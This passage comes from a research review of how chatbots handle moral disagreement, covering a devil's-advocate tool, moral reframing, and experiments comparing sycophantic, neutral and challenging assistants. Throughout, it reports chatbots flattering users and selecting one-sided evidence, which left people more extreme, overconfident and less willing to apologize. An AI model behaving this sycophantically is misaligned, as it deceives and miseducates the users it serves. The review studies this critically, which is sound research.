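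5. Looking back. Other copies of the model analyse the transcript. Ana sees where she and the opponent agreed, where they disagreed, and where they might agree on matters they didn't discuss. She also sees an assessment of her "epistemic humility", based on how far she acknowledged uncertainty and engaged with counterarguments, and a visual display of how strongly values such as autonomy, harm and fairness featured in the conversation.

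The written profile, the most distinctive part of the design, gives the chatbot a fixed position to keep to. A chatbot that improvises its opposition may gradually adopt the user's wording, give in too easily, or simply reverse whatever the user says.

The user still shapes the opponent because the profile starts from the user's summary. If Ana talks only about control, her opponent may be an expert on the limits of control who never mentions Ben's religious reasons. Two supporters of assisted dying could also meet different opponents and hear different arguments. A designer could reduce both problems by using one profile for every supporter, written with help from people who oppose assisted dying. Those people could also rate how well the profile represents them, as participants did in Poole-Dayan's study of viewpoint coverage.

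The humility assessment also needs care, because someone can listen closely, reflect, and remain certain that torture is wrong. If the model gives higher marks for hedging, it will reward weaker convictions. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues make the same criticism of tools that push people toward the midpoint.

### Risks, safeguards and missing evidence

Sixteen experts from several disciplines tried CONSIDER at a seminar in February 2026. Seven risks emerged from their discussion, and the table lists them with the prototype's current response to each.

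| Risk | How it could arise | Response so far |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | Users prefer arguing with a chatbot because it is easier than arguing with people | Presents the tool as preparation for human conversations |
| Belief offloading | Users adopt the chatbot's wording of their values and leave the reasoning to it | Asks users to check and correct the summary |
| Homogeneity of values | The model draws its opponents from a narrow range of moral outlooks | None yet; the team suggests bias tests and more varied training raters |
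| Techno-solutionism | People come to see a social and political problem as a technical one | No specific safeguard |
| Entrenchment | A challenge to someone's identity makes them more certain | Moderates the tone; the effect is untested |
| Playing to win | Users treat the session as a contest | Asks questions and looks for the source of the disagreement |
| Psychological harm | The argument distresses users, especially vulnerable ones | No distress detection yet |

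The gap in the last row is serious. A user who has had an abortion, or whose parent is dying, could find it painful to argue with an unyielding opponent, and carefully written instructions can't guarantee a suitable reply every time. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues want future versions to detect distress and adjust the intensity of the argument.

CONSIDER also can't search for evidence. It is instructed to explore users' factual claims with curiosity, without necessarily disputing them. This keeps the conversation on values, but a user could finish a session with a false belief about how assisted dying works in practice. The team adds that the tool assumes a liberal tradition of individual autonomy and open debate, and might be counterproductive in communities that treat disagreement or moral authority differently.

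So far, CONSIDER is only a design with working software. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues report no data on whether it clarifies anyone's values, improves understanding of opponents or reduces hostility, or on whether people would use it more than once. They propose controlled experiments on understanding, and longer studies of whether users become more willing to discuss these subjects with other people. They also suggest building the method into general-purpose assistants, which could switch to structured disagreement when a contested moral question comes up. This would involve the same trade-off as a devil's-advocate mode that is on by default.

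### Arguing in the listener's moral terms

Moral reframing, which means arguing for the other side's policy by appealing to values the listener already holds, has far more experimental evidence behind it. Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer tested it in experiments summarized by Stanford University (2015). Conservatives found a case for same-sex marriage more persuasive when it appealed to patriotism and loyalty than when it appealed to fairness and equality. Liberals supported high military spending more when the argument presented the armed forces as a way out of poverty and inequality.

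In the marriage experiment, which had 261 participants, conservatives who read the loyalty argument scored 0.58 points higher on a five-point scale of support than those who read the fairness argument. They also scored 0.52 points higher than conservatives who read about the history of skiing, though the confidence interval ran from 0.02 to 1.02. "Conservatives" here means people one standard deviation to the right of the average in a fairly liberal sample, or about 4.9 on a seven-point scale where 4 meant moderate. The result therefore provides little evidence about firm conservatives.

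Later results are mixed, though *Willingness to Use Moral Reframing* (Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla, 2024) lists more successes than failures. One of the successes was a field experiment, *Personalizing Moral Reframing in Interpersonal Conversation* (Kalla and colleagues, 2022). Canvassers fitted their arguments to the moral values each person expressed, and people became more supportive of abortion rights.

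Moral framing has been harder to use successfully on climate change. In *Red, white, and blue enough to be green*, Wolsko and colleagues (2016) reported success with conservative framing. Voit, Twardawski and Fischer (2026) repeated the work in two preregistered studies in *The limits of moral framing in promoting pro-environmentalism*, and found that appeals to conservative values did not narrow the divide between liberals and conservatives. Feinberg and Willer have suggested that some failures result from badly constructed messages. That may be true, but the explanation is too convenient unless researchers can identify a bad message before they see the results.

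Another possible explanation is that researchers guess people's values wrongly. *Red, blue, and morally alike* (Reinero, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 3,455 people, in which most liberals and most conservatives had the same top moral value, care and compassion. Climate messages that matched a person's actual top value modestly increased concern and support for policies, but messages based on a wrong assumption about that value backfired among moderates and conservatives. An assistant that infers a user's moral values from their party could easily make this mistake, while one that asks, as CONSIDER does in its second stage, would be less likely to.

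Reframing also did poorly in the largest test with chatbots. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults talk with AI models about political issues. They randomly told the models either to use one of several strategies or just to be as persuasive as possible. Models told to use moral reframing persuaded people significantly less than models told just to be persuasive. Models told to provide information did best, moving opinions by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for models told just to be persuasive.

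This undermines the assumption that reframing is the most persuasive thing a chatbot can do. It doesn't prove that reframing itself fails, because a model can follow the instruction clumsily or use up space it would otherwise have filled with facts. The informative approach has its own drawback, since the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

### Which reasons people get to hear

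Even when reframing works, it can leave an opponent's actual reasons unheard. PsyPost's *Liberals hesitate to share progressive causes framed with conservative moral language* describes an experiment with messages for and against abortion rights, each written in two moral vocabularies. One appealed to autonomy, rights and harm to individuals, and the other to family, social order and purity. The arguments in this table are illustrative:

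| | Rights and harm | Family, order and sanctity |
|---|---|---|
| For abortion rights | (1) A woman has the right to decide what happens to her body. | (2) Parents who choose when to have a child can take better care of their family. |
| Against abortion rights | (3) A fetus is a vulnerable human being, and abortion does it the gravest harm. | (4) Life is sacred, and nobody may destroy it. |

Suppose a liberal supporter of abortion rights starts with argument 1 and a conservative opponent starts with argument 4. An assistant that reframes would give the supporter argument 3 and the opponent argument 2. Each would then have heard a case for the other side's policy, but they would have no arguments in common. An assistant that presents each side's own reasons to the other would give the supporter argument 4 and the opponent argument 1, so both would know the same two arguments.

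The contrast is less sharp in real life, because many opponents of abortion sincerely believe argument 3. In that case, reframing just means choosing the sincere reason the listener is most likely to appreciate. Reframing becomes a problem when hardly anyone on the other side holds the reframed reason. In one experiment, Feinberg and Willer tried to win conservatives over to universal healthcare by arguing that uninsured people mean more unclean, infected and diseased Americans. The argument raised conservatives' support for the Affordable Care Act, but a conservative who accepted it would have learned nothing about why most supporters want universal healthcare, and might think less of the sick.

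People often seem to sense that a reframed argument isn't theirs. In the abortion experiment, liberals were less willing to share the message supporting abortion rights when it was written in terms of family, order and purity. Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla asked 249 American liberals to choose a message for persuading conservatives about the environment. Although 73 percent chose the one with conservative values, mainly because they expected it to work, participants overall felt that the liberal one was truer to themselves. Few people reframe without prompting. Fewer than 10 percent of Feinberg and Willer's participants appealed to their opponents' values when asked to write a persuasive message, and according to *Persuasion in Online Conversations Is Associated with Alignment in Expressed Human Values*, a cash prize for being persuasive made little difference.

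A chatbot can easily produce any number of such arguments, so personalized assistants could make reframing much more common. If each user heard every policy defended only in their own moral language, people might agree on more policies but understand each other's values less.

An exercise called moral perspective-taking avoids some of this by having people write the opposing argument themselves, with the help of moral framing. Hurst and Hurst (2026), in *Moral perspective-taking can reduce polarization around climate policy in the United States*, tested it in four online studies on subjects such as fracking bans and found that it can moderate people's views. It could be a useful addition to CONSIDER, where the AI formulates the opposing view, but its main result is again a measure of moderation.

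### What should count as success

Hohnen-Ford and colleagues call the choice of aim "the goal problem". They point out that movement on a scale doesn't show that anyone has thought harder. For example, the instructions for the steering chatbot in the study by Teng and colleagues described the main goal as making people's moral ratings "more justified and more reflective". Yet for someone who began at the midpoint, the instructions called for a change in a random direction, so a rating could count as more reflective whether it went up or down.

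*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses a different standard, comparing a chatbot's influence with that of a deliberative poll. In such a poll, a representative sample of citizens answers a survey, reads balanced briefing materials, discusses the issues in small groups, questions competing experts, and answers the survey again. The idea is that people who disagree about which way opinion should move might still agree that this is a fair way to change it.

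Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. They had 4,088 people in the United States each talk with one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Three quarters of the participants discussed a policy topic, and the rest chatted about travel. The models received no instruction to persuade. For each proposal, the researchers calculated how far average opinion moved after the chats and compared this with the movement in the original poll.

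The two sets of changes were positively related, both for proposals on US politics (*p* = 0.02) and for proposals on how chatbots should behave (*p* = 0.01). The travel chats showed no such relationship. The six models had similar effects, even though participants liked some of them much more than others.

However, the chatbots did not reproduce the polls' effect on division. In the polls, the average gap between Democrats and Republicans had shrunk by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10. After the chats, it was 0.03 points wider, a change that could easily be due to chance. The overall spread of opinions had fallen by 0.13 points in the polls. It grew by about 0.1 points after the chats, but this growth was not significantly different from that in the travel group. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models' sycophancy may be the reason, though they didn't test this.

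The averages can match while the effects on division differ. For example, suppose Democrats start at 8 on a proposal and Republicans at 2, in equal numbers.

| | Democrats | Republicans | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 8 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| After a deliberative poll | 8 | 3 | 5.5 | 5 |
| After separate chats | 9 | 2 | 5.5 | 7 |

Average opinion rises by half a point in both cases, but the parties move closer together after the poll and further apart after the chats. Hewitt and colleagues found that the correlation with the polls also held within groups defined by party, which makes such a stark difference less likely. Still, changes can correlate strongly and differ in size, and small differences in size can add up to a wider gap between the parties.

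The standard is also hard to apply to radical moral disagreements. Of the 65 proposals, 36 were about chatbots, and the rest were about taxes, benefits, energy and voting. None was about abortion or assisted dying, and the researchers left out immigration because the relevant information had changed since the last poll. Deliberative polls depend on experts to choose the briefing materials, and their choices would be especially contentious when the two sides distrust each other's experts. Hewitt and colleagues don't want companies to train models to match the polls, partly because a chatbot could produce the same shift in opinion in a very different way.

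How people encounter opposing reasons matters a great deal for shared moral argument. Participants in a deliberative poll read the same briefing and hear one another's reasons, while chatbot users talk separately and may hear different ones. A more direct test of a tool like CONSIDER would be to ask Ana to explain why someone might oppose assisted dying, then have opponents judge whether she described their reasons fairly. She could pass this test even if her own answer on the survey scale stayed the same.

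## Experiments that let users choose an agreeable or a challenging chatbot

Nobody has measured whether people would return to CONSIDER for a second argument. The closest evidence comes from experiments that gave people agreeable and challenging chatbots and recorded which ones they enjoyed, trusted or chose. Most people preferred the agreeable ones, so these experiments are the best reason to fear that designs that challenge users will drive them away.

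### Political conversations

In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) had 3,285 people talk briefly with a chatbot in three experiments, which Hedrih (2026) describes in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. The first used GPT-4o and covered gun control, the second used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare, and the third used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini. In each, some people got a chatbot instructed to validate their views, and others got one instructed to question their beliefs and open them up to other perspectives. A control group talked about owning cats and dogs.

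People consistently preferred and chose the agreeable chatbot over the disagreeable one. They also thought the agreeable chatbot was unbiased and the disagreeable one highly biased. The second result is more worrying for common ground, because people have no reason to look for arguments left out by an assistant they think is neutral, and they have a ready excuse to ignore the arguments of one they think is biased.

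Iyer (2025) reports in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* that the agreeable chatbot made people's positions 2.68 points more extreme and raised their certainty by 4.04 points. But in the same experiment, GPT-4o without special instructions had no significant effect on extremity.

Accounts differ on whether the disagreeable chatbot made people less extreme and less certain. The abstract of the paper's first version reports that it did, and Iyer puts the fall in extremity at 2.28 points compared with the control group. Futurism's *Evidence Grows That AI Chatbots Are Dunning-Kruger Machines*, a later account, reports no reduction in extremity or certainty. It quotes a concluding sentence that differs from the one in the first abstract, so it probably describes a revised paper. If so, the revised paper no longer reports a benefit from the disagreeable chatbot but still reports the same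 harm from the agreeable one.

According to the later account, the disagreeable chatbot annoyed people without moderating their views. In Hruschka and Appel's study, however, both opposing chatbots made people's positions less extreme.

People also rated themselves higher on traits such as intelligence and empathy after talking with the agreeable chatbot, and Futurism reports that the disagreeable one lowered these ratings. People will be less willing to return to a product that makes them think less of themselves.

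### A choice among three assistants

Users readily choose an agreeable chatbot over a disagreeable one. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) also offered a neutral one in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*. They asked 500 US adults to describe a personal situation and discuss it for three turns with each of three assistants, labelled only A, B and C. The sycophantic assistant supported the person's view, the neutral one presented several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing, and the challenging one raised counterarguments. Participants then chose the assistant they most wanted to keep talking to.

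The sycophantic assistant received the most votes, 273 of 500 (54.6 percent). Ibrahim and colleagues give only this share in their text, but the other 227 votes must have split 125 to 102 (25.0 and 20.4 percent), because no other split produces their test statistic (χ² = 103.35). We can't tell from the statistic which of these two counts belongs to the neutral assistant.

People who chose the sycophantic assistant were especially likely to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging assistant were more likely to say that its advice was the most objective. People seem to have noticed this objectivity, but most wanted something else from the conversation. Still, 45 percent rejected the sycophantic assistant after trying it, so there is a large market for an alternative.

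The same team ran a three-week study with 1,364 people. Some had no assistant, and the rest were assigned one of the three and asked to have 12 conversations about matters such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The effects were small by the usual standards. Compared with the neutral group, people with the sycophantic assistant became 0.37 points more inclined, on a seven-point scale, to seek advice from it relative to friends and family. They were also a little less satisfied with their social interactions (5.51 versus 5.70), although they spent as much time with other people. Intellectual humility did not differ.

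In a separate experiment, people who had just talked with the sycophantic assistant felt more strongly than the neutral group that they had talked the matter through enough (*d* = 0.26). Ibrahim and colleagues tested only personal advice, but if the same feeling follows conversations about moral questions, users may hear fewer of the reasons that friends would have given them.

The three-week study also produced the most encouraging result for challenging designs. In the groups with an assistant, 84.3 percent of people completed all 12 conversations, and dropout did not differ significantly between the sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions. But participants earned about $12 an hour and a $10 bonus for finishing, so the result shows that people will tolerate a challenging assistant for three weeks when they are paid.

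### Advice about a quarrel

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, studied disputes between people who know each other. They are not the team that proposed the devil's-advocate button. The version published in *Science* in 2026 covers three experiments with 2,405 people, according to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*. Across 11 models, chatbots affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than humans did. In a set of Reddit posts where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51 percent of the time.

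In the most realistic experiment, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. A sycophantic version treated their behaviour as justified, while the other version treated it as unjustified. People who talked with the sycophantic version rated themselves 1.03 points more in the right on a seven-point scale than the other group did. They were also 0.49 points less willing to apologize, make amends or change.

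An exploratory analysis suggests that one reason is that the sycophantic answers mentioned the other person less often and were less likely to consider that person's perspective. This is a small-scale version of the problem with Ana and Ben. If two sisters quarrel about caring for their father and each consults an agreeable assistant, each could get better at explaining her own reasons without understanding her sister's any better.

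The other chatbot in the comparison had instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so some of the difference may come from people accepting that verdict rather than from the sycophantic version's effect. Ibrahim and colleagues tested this by comparing a sycophantic assistant with a neutral one in a preregistered study of 1,099 people. After a single conversation, the sycophantic assistant did not make people blame the other person more or take that person's perspective less than the neutral one did. An assistant that takes no side may therefore do little to help people see the other side, and Cheng's result doesn't establish that removing the flattery would be enough to do so.

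### One-sided facts and pleasant validation

Sycophancy includes at least two behaviors, telling people they are right to feel as they do and choosing evidence that supports them. Rathje and colleagues separated these in their third experiment by having half of the agreeable chatbots support the person's view with facts and the other half only validate it. They divided the disagreeable chatbots in the same way.

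People who talked to an agreeable chatbot ended up with more extreme attitudes than people who talked to a disagreeable one, but the difference was significant only when the chatbots supplied facts. Rathje and colleagues conclude that one-sided facts change attitudes, while validation accounts for people's enjoyment of the conversation.

A significant difference in one pair of groups and none in the other is suggestive, but it isn't proof that the two differences are themselves different. The explanation does make sense, though. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show that evidence chosen to fit a belief can mislead even a perfectly rational person who doesn't know how it was chosen. The argument uses Bayes' rule:

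new odds = old odds × (chance of seeing this evidence if the belief is true ÷ chance of seeing it if the belief is false)

Suppose Ana is 75 percent confident that legal assisted dying would not put pressure on vulnerable patients, or odds of 3 to 1. Her assistant shows her a supportive study. She assumes that the assistant picks studies impartially and that a supportive study is twice as likely to turn up if she is right as if she is wrong, so she doubles her odds to 6 to 1. Two more supportive studies take her to 24 to 1, or 96 percent. But if the assistant picked all three because they supported her view, she would have seen supportive studies whether or not she was right. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and she should still be 75 percent confident.

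Batista and Griffiths tested this with a guessing game. They told 557 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule, and a chatbot supplied further examples over three rounds. The rule was that all the numbers were even, but people tend to guess a narrower rule, such as "goes up by two".

| How the chatbot chose examples | People who found the rule |
|---|---|
| At random from a list of even numbers | 29.5% |
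| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% |
| No instructions about examples, but told to be agreeable | 11.8% |
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% |
| Ordinary GPT-5.1 behaviour | 5.9% |

The ordinary chatbot did about as badly as one told to confirm people's guesses, and it raised their confidence by a similar amount. Examples chosen to contradict people, as a devil's-advocate mode might do, helped about half as many of them as examples chosen without regard to their guesses (second row). The comparison is loose because the examples were draws from a list of numbers, not moral arguments. Still, the result fits the idea that people learn most from a fair selection, even compared with one that always opposes them.

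If users enjoy an agreeable chatbot because it validates them, and the harm comes from its choice of facts, a designer could build an assistant that is warm toward the user but presents both sides of the question. It might tell Ana that wanting control over the end of one's life is a serious reason that many thoughtful people share, and then explain why Ben thinks a doctor must never intend a death. Ana would get the same arguments as Ben, and she might enjoy the conversation nearly as much as flattery.

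This works only if the validation is honest. An assistant can acknowledge that a reason is serious without telling Ana that her conclusion is correct. If it told both Ana and Ben they were right, it would be flattering them both.

### Tests of a warm tone with unwelcome content

Cheng and colleagues came close to testing this design when they had 804 people imagine themselves in someone else's conflict. Each person read one reply, which either took their side or told them they were in the wrong. Each kind of reply was written in both a machine-like style and the style of a close friend, so the experiment varied tone and verdict separately.

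The style didn't change how far people thought they were in the right, but it did affect whether they would use the model again. The published coefficients imply that, in the machine-like style, people rated their likelihood of returning 0.83 points higher on a seven-point scale after an agreeable reply than after a critical one. In the friendly style, this advantage shrank to about 0.26 points. For moral trust, which covers qualities such as honesty and goodwill, the advantage fell from 0.61 points to roughly zero.

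This is encouraging because friendliness seems to have made criticism much easier to forgive without weakening it. However, the effect on return is only just significant, and people read a single reply about an imaginary problem. The Decoder reports that in the *Science* version, a machine-neutral tone did not change the harm from sycophancy. This agrees with the finding about judgments but doesn't show whether the finding about return held up.

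In political conversations, the strongest support comes from Hruschka and Appel, who found that people were much more willing to talk again to a receptive opposing chatbot than to a blunt one. But the receptive chatbot argued only one side. Song and colleagues included a chatbot that gave both sides. Students' average trust ratings were 5.49 for this balanced chatbot, 5.17 for one that supported them and 4.56 for one that opposed them. The students described both the balanced and the supportive chatbot as friendly and knowledgeable. With 83 students, the difference in trust between those two could easily be chance, but there is no sign that hearing both sides put people off.

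In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people discuss content moderation, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One version had no special instructions, and two were sycophantic to different degrees. The fourth, an "objective" version, was told to judge claims on their merits and change its position only if the user gave it a good reason. It was also told to stay respectful and not to disagree for the sake of it.

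People still rated the objective version lower on respect than the most sycophantic version (3.66 against 4.47 out of 5). They were less satisfied with it than with any other version, and trusted it less than the default, which had no special instructions (3.73 against 4.26). It was also the most likely to leave people less confident, doing so in 13.9 percent of discussions, compared with 3.6 percent for the default. Instructing a chatbot to be respectful may not make users feel respected.

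Naveed and Fain acknowledge that they didn't separate tone from agreement, and the two changed together in their benchmark tests. On a standard set of personal questions, the objective version validated users in 50 percent of its replies, compared with 78 percent for the default, and accepted the user's framing in 20 percent, compared with 50 percent. People may have disliked the reduced warmth, the reduced agreement or both.

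Common tests of sycophancy make it hard to separate the effects of honesty from those of lost warmth. *FIGS* (2026) created 50 pairs of replies with the same warm opening and the same reasoning but different conclusions. The validation test that Naveed and Fain used flagged every reply on one side of the pairs and 96 percent on the other. A company that trained its model to score well on this test might remove warmth along with flattery, and then blame honesty when users left.

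Ibrahim and colleagues gave all three assistants identical instructions on tone, but they also ran the neutral assistant's replies through a second step that removed any remaining validating language. Their experiment therefore shows that people prefer support to deliberate neutrality. It did not include an assistant that supported the person while presenting both sides.

Friendly contact can also succeed by avoiding the argument. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), one chatbot represented an ordinary consumer who supports the other party. Its instructions were to be curious and funny, acknowledge what was reasonable in the other side's outlook, admit its own side's mistakes, and steer away from politics, religion and other sensitive subjects. This could reduce affective polarization, but Ana would learn nothing about why Ben opposes assisted dying.

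A proper test would vary tone and content independently. Researchers would give people assistants that were either warm or plain and that presented either one side or both, let them choose which to keep using, and then ask them to state the other side's reasons.

### What the choices reveal about retention

The challenging chatbots in these experiments received quite different instructions, and the evidence on whether people would return to them varies in strength.

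| Study | Alternative to the sycophantic chatbot | Evidence and rung | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rathje and colleagues | Questions the user's beliefs | Enjoyment (2) and choice (4) | Sycophantic preferred on both |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Neutral, or points out flaws in reasoning | Choice after three turns with each (3 to 4) | 54.6% chose the sycophantic one |
| Cheng and colleagues | Tells users they are in the wrong | Stated likelihood of reuse (3) | 13% higher for the sycophantic one |
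| Naveed and Fain | Independent but respectful | Satisfaction (2) and number of exchanges (5) | Lower satisfaction; no detectable difference in exchanges |

In Ibrahim's study, people only named the assistant they would want to continue with, so their choice falls between two rungs. The number of exchanges in Naveed and Fain's study is on a higher rung, but the result is weak because conversations were limited to seven turns and averaged between three and four with every version.

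The guessing game provides a small piece of behavioural evidence that some people leave when the examples stop confirming what they think, even during a paid task that takes about five minutes. Among people whose examples always fitted their guess, 1.8 percent failed to give a final confidence rating, compared with 16.1 percent of those who got random examples, the group that learned the most.

These findings suggest that a confrontational assistant would be commercially risky, but they are much weaker evidence against a balanced one. In PARETO, balanced answers lowered people's approval by less than a tenth on average compared with answers arguing their own side. The findings also give companies little reason to make their models more sycophantic than they already are, since Naveed and Fain found no significant gain in respect, satisfaction or trust from adding sycophancy to the default.

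Companies' experience with agreeable chatbots is mixed. OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in 2025 after a public backlash over its sycophancy, so users can find a model too flattering. Yet Futurism notes that many ChatGPT fans still prefer GPT-4o to its successors because it was more personable and sycophantic. Neither episode shows how many people stopped using the product. No company seems to have published retention figures from before and after making a model less agreeable, although several could calculate them.

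Small experiments can't fill this gap. If 5 percent of subscribers to an agreeable assistant cancelled each month, compared with 6 percent for a balanced one, the agreeable assistant would keep 54 percent of its original subscribers after a year and the balanced one 48 percent. A company would care about that difference. But detecting the difference in cancellations within one month would take about 8,000 people in each group, which is far more than any of these studies had, though a company could randomly assign that many users in an afternoon.

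One non-confrontational change worth testing this way is to have the assistant turn the user's statement into a question before answering. Fortune (2026) describes a working paper from the UK's AI Security Institute in which this made a chatbot less sycophantic. For example, "Assisted dying should be legal" would become "Should assisted dying be legal?" Ana and Ben would then, in effect, be asking the same question, and the assistant could still be kind to both of them.

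## An ordinary chatbot tested on thirty decisions

Most of the experiments described so far compared one specially instructed chatbot with another, or with a chat about an unrelated subject, so they seldom show whether a special design works better than the assistant people already use. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, compared an ordinary chatbot with no chatbot. The ordinary chatbot brought people with opposite inclinations closer together, even though it tended to side with each person. A special design has to do better than an ordinary chatbot to justify the extra effort.

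### Ten decisions each

In March 2026, 1,510 US adults each made ten decisions from a set of thirty. Conlon and Schwardmann took the tasks from an earlier study by other economists, so they couldn't select ones that suited a hypothesis. Some tasks had a correct answer, such as working out a tax bill. Others depended on taste, such as what to pay for coffee, or on moral judgment, such as how much of $3 to give to a stranger. Every decision followed the same steps:

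1. The person read about the task and answered two questions to check that they understood it.
2. They said which way they were leaning. In the giving task, the options were to send little or nothing, or to send a substantial amount.
3. A computer assigned them at random to no chat, an ordinary chatbot or a more sycophantic one. Each person met all three conditions over the ten tasks.
4. Those with a chatbot talked to it for two and a half to four minutes. A prepared first message described the task and stated their leaning, and they could edit it before sending.
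5. They made their final decision, which in most tasks could affect a real payment.

Both chatbots ran on either GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 and had the same short instructions to hold a friendly conversation. The more sycophantic one had an extra sentence telling it to help people feel confident in their leaning and their reasons.

### The gap between opposite leanings

Conlon and Schwardmann define polarization as the difference between the average final choice of people who leaned one way and that of people who leaned the other. If "up" means toward the higher end of the scale, a chatbot's effect is

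change in the gap = (shift among people leaning up) − (shift among people leaning down)

A negative result means that the two groups moved closer together. Suppose half of the people in the giving task lean toward a large gift and half toward a small one. The amounts in this table are invented:

| | Leaning toward a large gift | Leaning toward a small gift | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No chat | $2.00 | $0.50 | $1.25 | $1.50 |
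| A chatbot that draws the groups together | $1.80 | $0.70 | $1.25 | $1.10 |
| A chatbot that makes everyone more generous | $2.30 | $0.80 | $1.55 | $1.50 |

The first chatbot shifts one group down by $0.20 and the other up by $0.20, so the gap between them narrows by $0.40. If the standard deviation is $1, polarization falls by 0.4 standard deviations. The average alone wouldn't show this drop, as in the earlier comparison of deliberative polls with separate chats. The second chatbot raises the average but doesn't change the gap.

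This measure comes closer to measuring fragmentation than one person's change of attitude does, because it compares people who started on opposite sides. But it measures only choices, and two people can make the same choice for different reasons. It also ignores differences within each group, so the gap between the groups could shrink while choices overall become more spread out.

### What the two chatbots did

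Without a chat, the two groups' choices differed by 1.03 standard deviations on average. The ordinary chatbot reduced this gap by 0.22, or about a fifth, and both groups moved by similar amounts. People in the no-chat condition had also stated a leaning, so regression to the mean can't explain the result.

The chatbot did this while favouring the user's side. Conlon and Schwardmann had another model check the transcripts for 201 considerations, each supporting one of the options. They report that the ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise a consideration if it supported the user's leaning. That figure is about twice what it should be because it adds the differences for the two sides of the question instead of averaging them. Their coefficients imply an average difference of about 14 points, which fits their separate finding that 62 percent of the considerations the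 chatbot raised supported the user's leaning.

The first two columns of figures below come from the same coefficients:

| Chatbot | Supporting considerations it raised | Opposing considerations it raised | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40% | 26% | −0.22 |
| More sycophantic | 45% | 15% | −0.03 (not significant) |

The instruction to be more sycophantic added only a few supporting considerations but removed about two fifths of the opposing ones, and most of the narrowing of the gap in choices disappeared. The more sycophantic chatbot also widened the gap in people's confidence that a particular side was right by 0.12 standard deviations. With the instruction, GPT-4o still narrowed the gap in choices somewhat, while GPT-5.2 did not.

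The headline figure for the ordinary chatbot is probably a little too high. Three tasks offered only two options, such as cooperating with a partner or not. If nearly everyone follows their leaning in such a task, almost any change of mind will narrow the gap, even a careless one. When Conlon and Schwardmann replaced these choices with people's certainty about them, the overall reduction fell to 0.13.

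The result for moral tasks is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract lists moral decisions among those where the gap narrowed, and the eight moral tasks did not differ significantly from the rest. But on those eight tasks alone, the gap narrowed by only 0.07, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a reduction of 0.21 to an increase of 0.07. The gap may therefore have narrowed as much for moral decisions as for others, or hardly at all.

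Even so, few of the experts surveyed expected these results. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 experts in economics, psychology, computer science and related subjects, and 82.3 percent predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would widen the gap. Only six predicted both that it would narrow the gap and that more sycophancy would reduce the narrowing. The experts who made predictions for separate tasks expected the gap to widen most on the moral ones, by an average of 0.13, which lies outside the confidence interval.

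### Why an agreeable chatbot could narrow the gap

Conlon and Schwardmann think the chatbot's useful information outweighed its agreeable framing. People have usually already thought of the reasons for their own leaning, so the opposing reasons are more likely to be new to them. Suppose someone who leans toward a small gift has four reasons for keeping the money. The chatbot mentions three of these and adds two reasons for giving that she hadn't considered. Sixty percent of the reasons it mentions support her leaning, but the only new ones are reasons to give.

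They also suggest that a little validation may make people more willing to listen, and that people may have learned to discount a chatbot's praise, as they do praise in an advertisement.

Two published transcripts show how this could work. In a task where three people could each pay into a common fund, two participants leaned toward contributing little. The ordinary chatbot told one of them that each dollar would return only 40 cents to the giver, but also that the group would gain. That participant contributed $1.61 of $3. The more sycophantic chatbot praised the caution of the other participant, who contributed nothing. Two conversations prove very little, but they illustrate the difference between agreeing with someone and leaving out the other side.

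The best evidence for this account is that the gap narrowed less where the chatbot raised a larger share of supporting considerations. This share predicted the outcome better than the chatbot's level of agreement with people did, and flattery was the weakest predictor. In the seven tasks with correct answers, the ordinary chatbot also reduced errors by 0.12 standard deviations, so people must have learned something. Extra thinking time is unlikely to explain the results, because conversations with both chatbots averaged three minutes and only the ordinary one clearly narrowed the gap.

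Another piece of evidence is less convincing. People became more certain of their decisions after talking with the ordinary chatbot, and Conlon and Schwardmann take this as a sign that people found it informative. But on questions without a correct answer, the more sycophantic chatbot raised certainty more, by 0.19 standard deviations compared with 0.12 for the ordinary one. People can evidently gain certainty from encouragement as well as information.

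### Did people hear the same arguments?

Conlon and Schwardmann did not calculate how many considerations people on opposite sides had in common, which would have measured fragmentation more directly. We can estimate this roughly from their figures if we assume that each task has as many considerations on one side as on the other, and that the chatbot chooses among them independently at the average rates in the table above. Overlap is again the number of considerations that both people heard divided by the number that at least one heard.

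| Chatbot | Overlap between people who lean the same way | Overlap between people who lean opposite ways |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 21% | 19% |
| More sycophantic | 23% | 13% |

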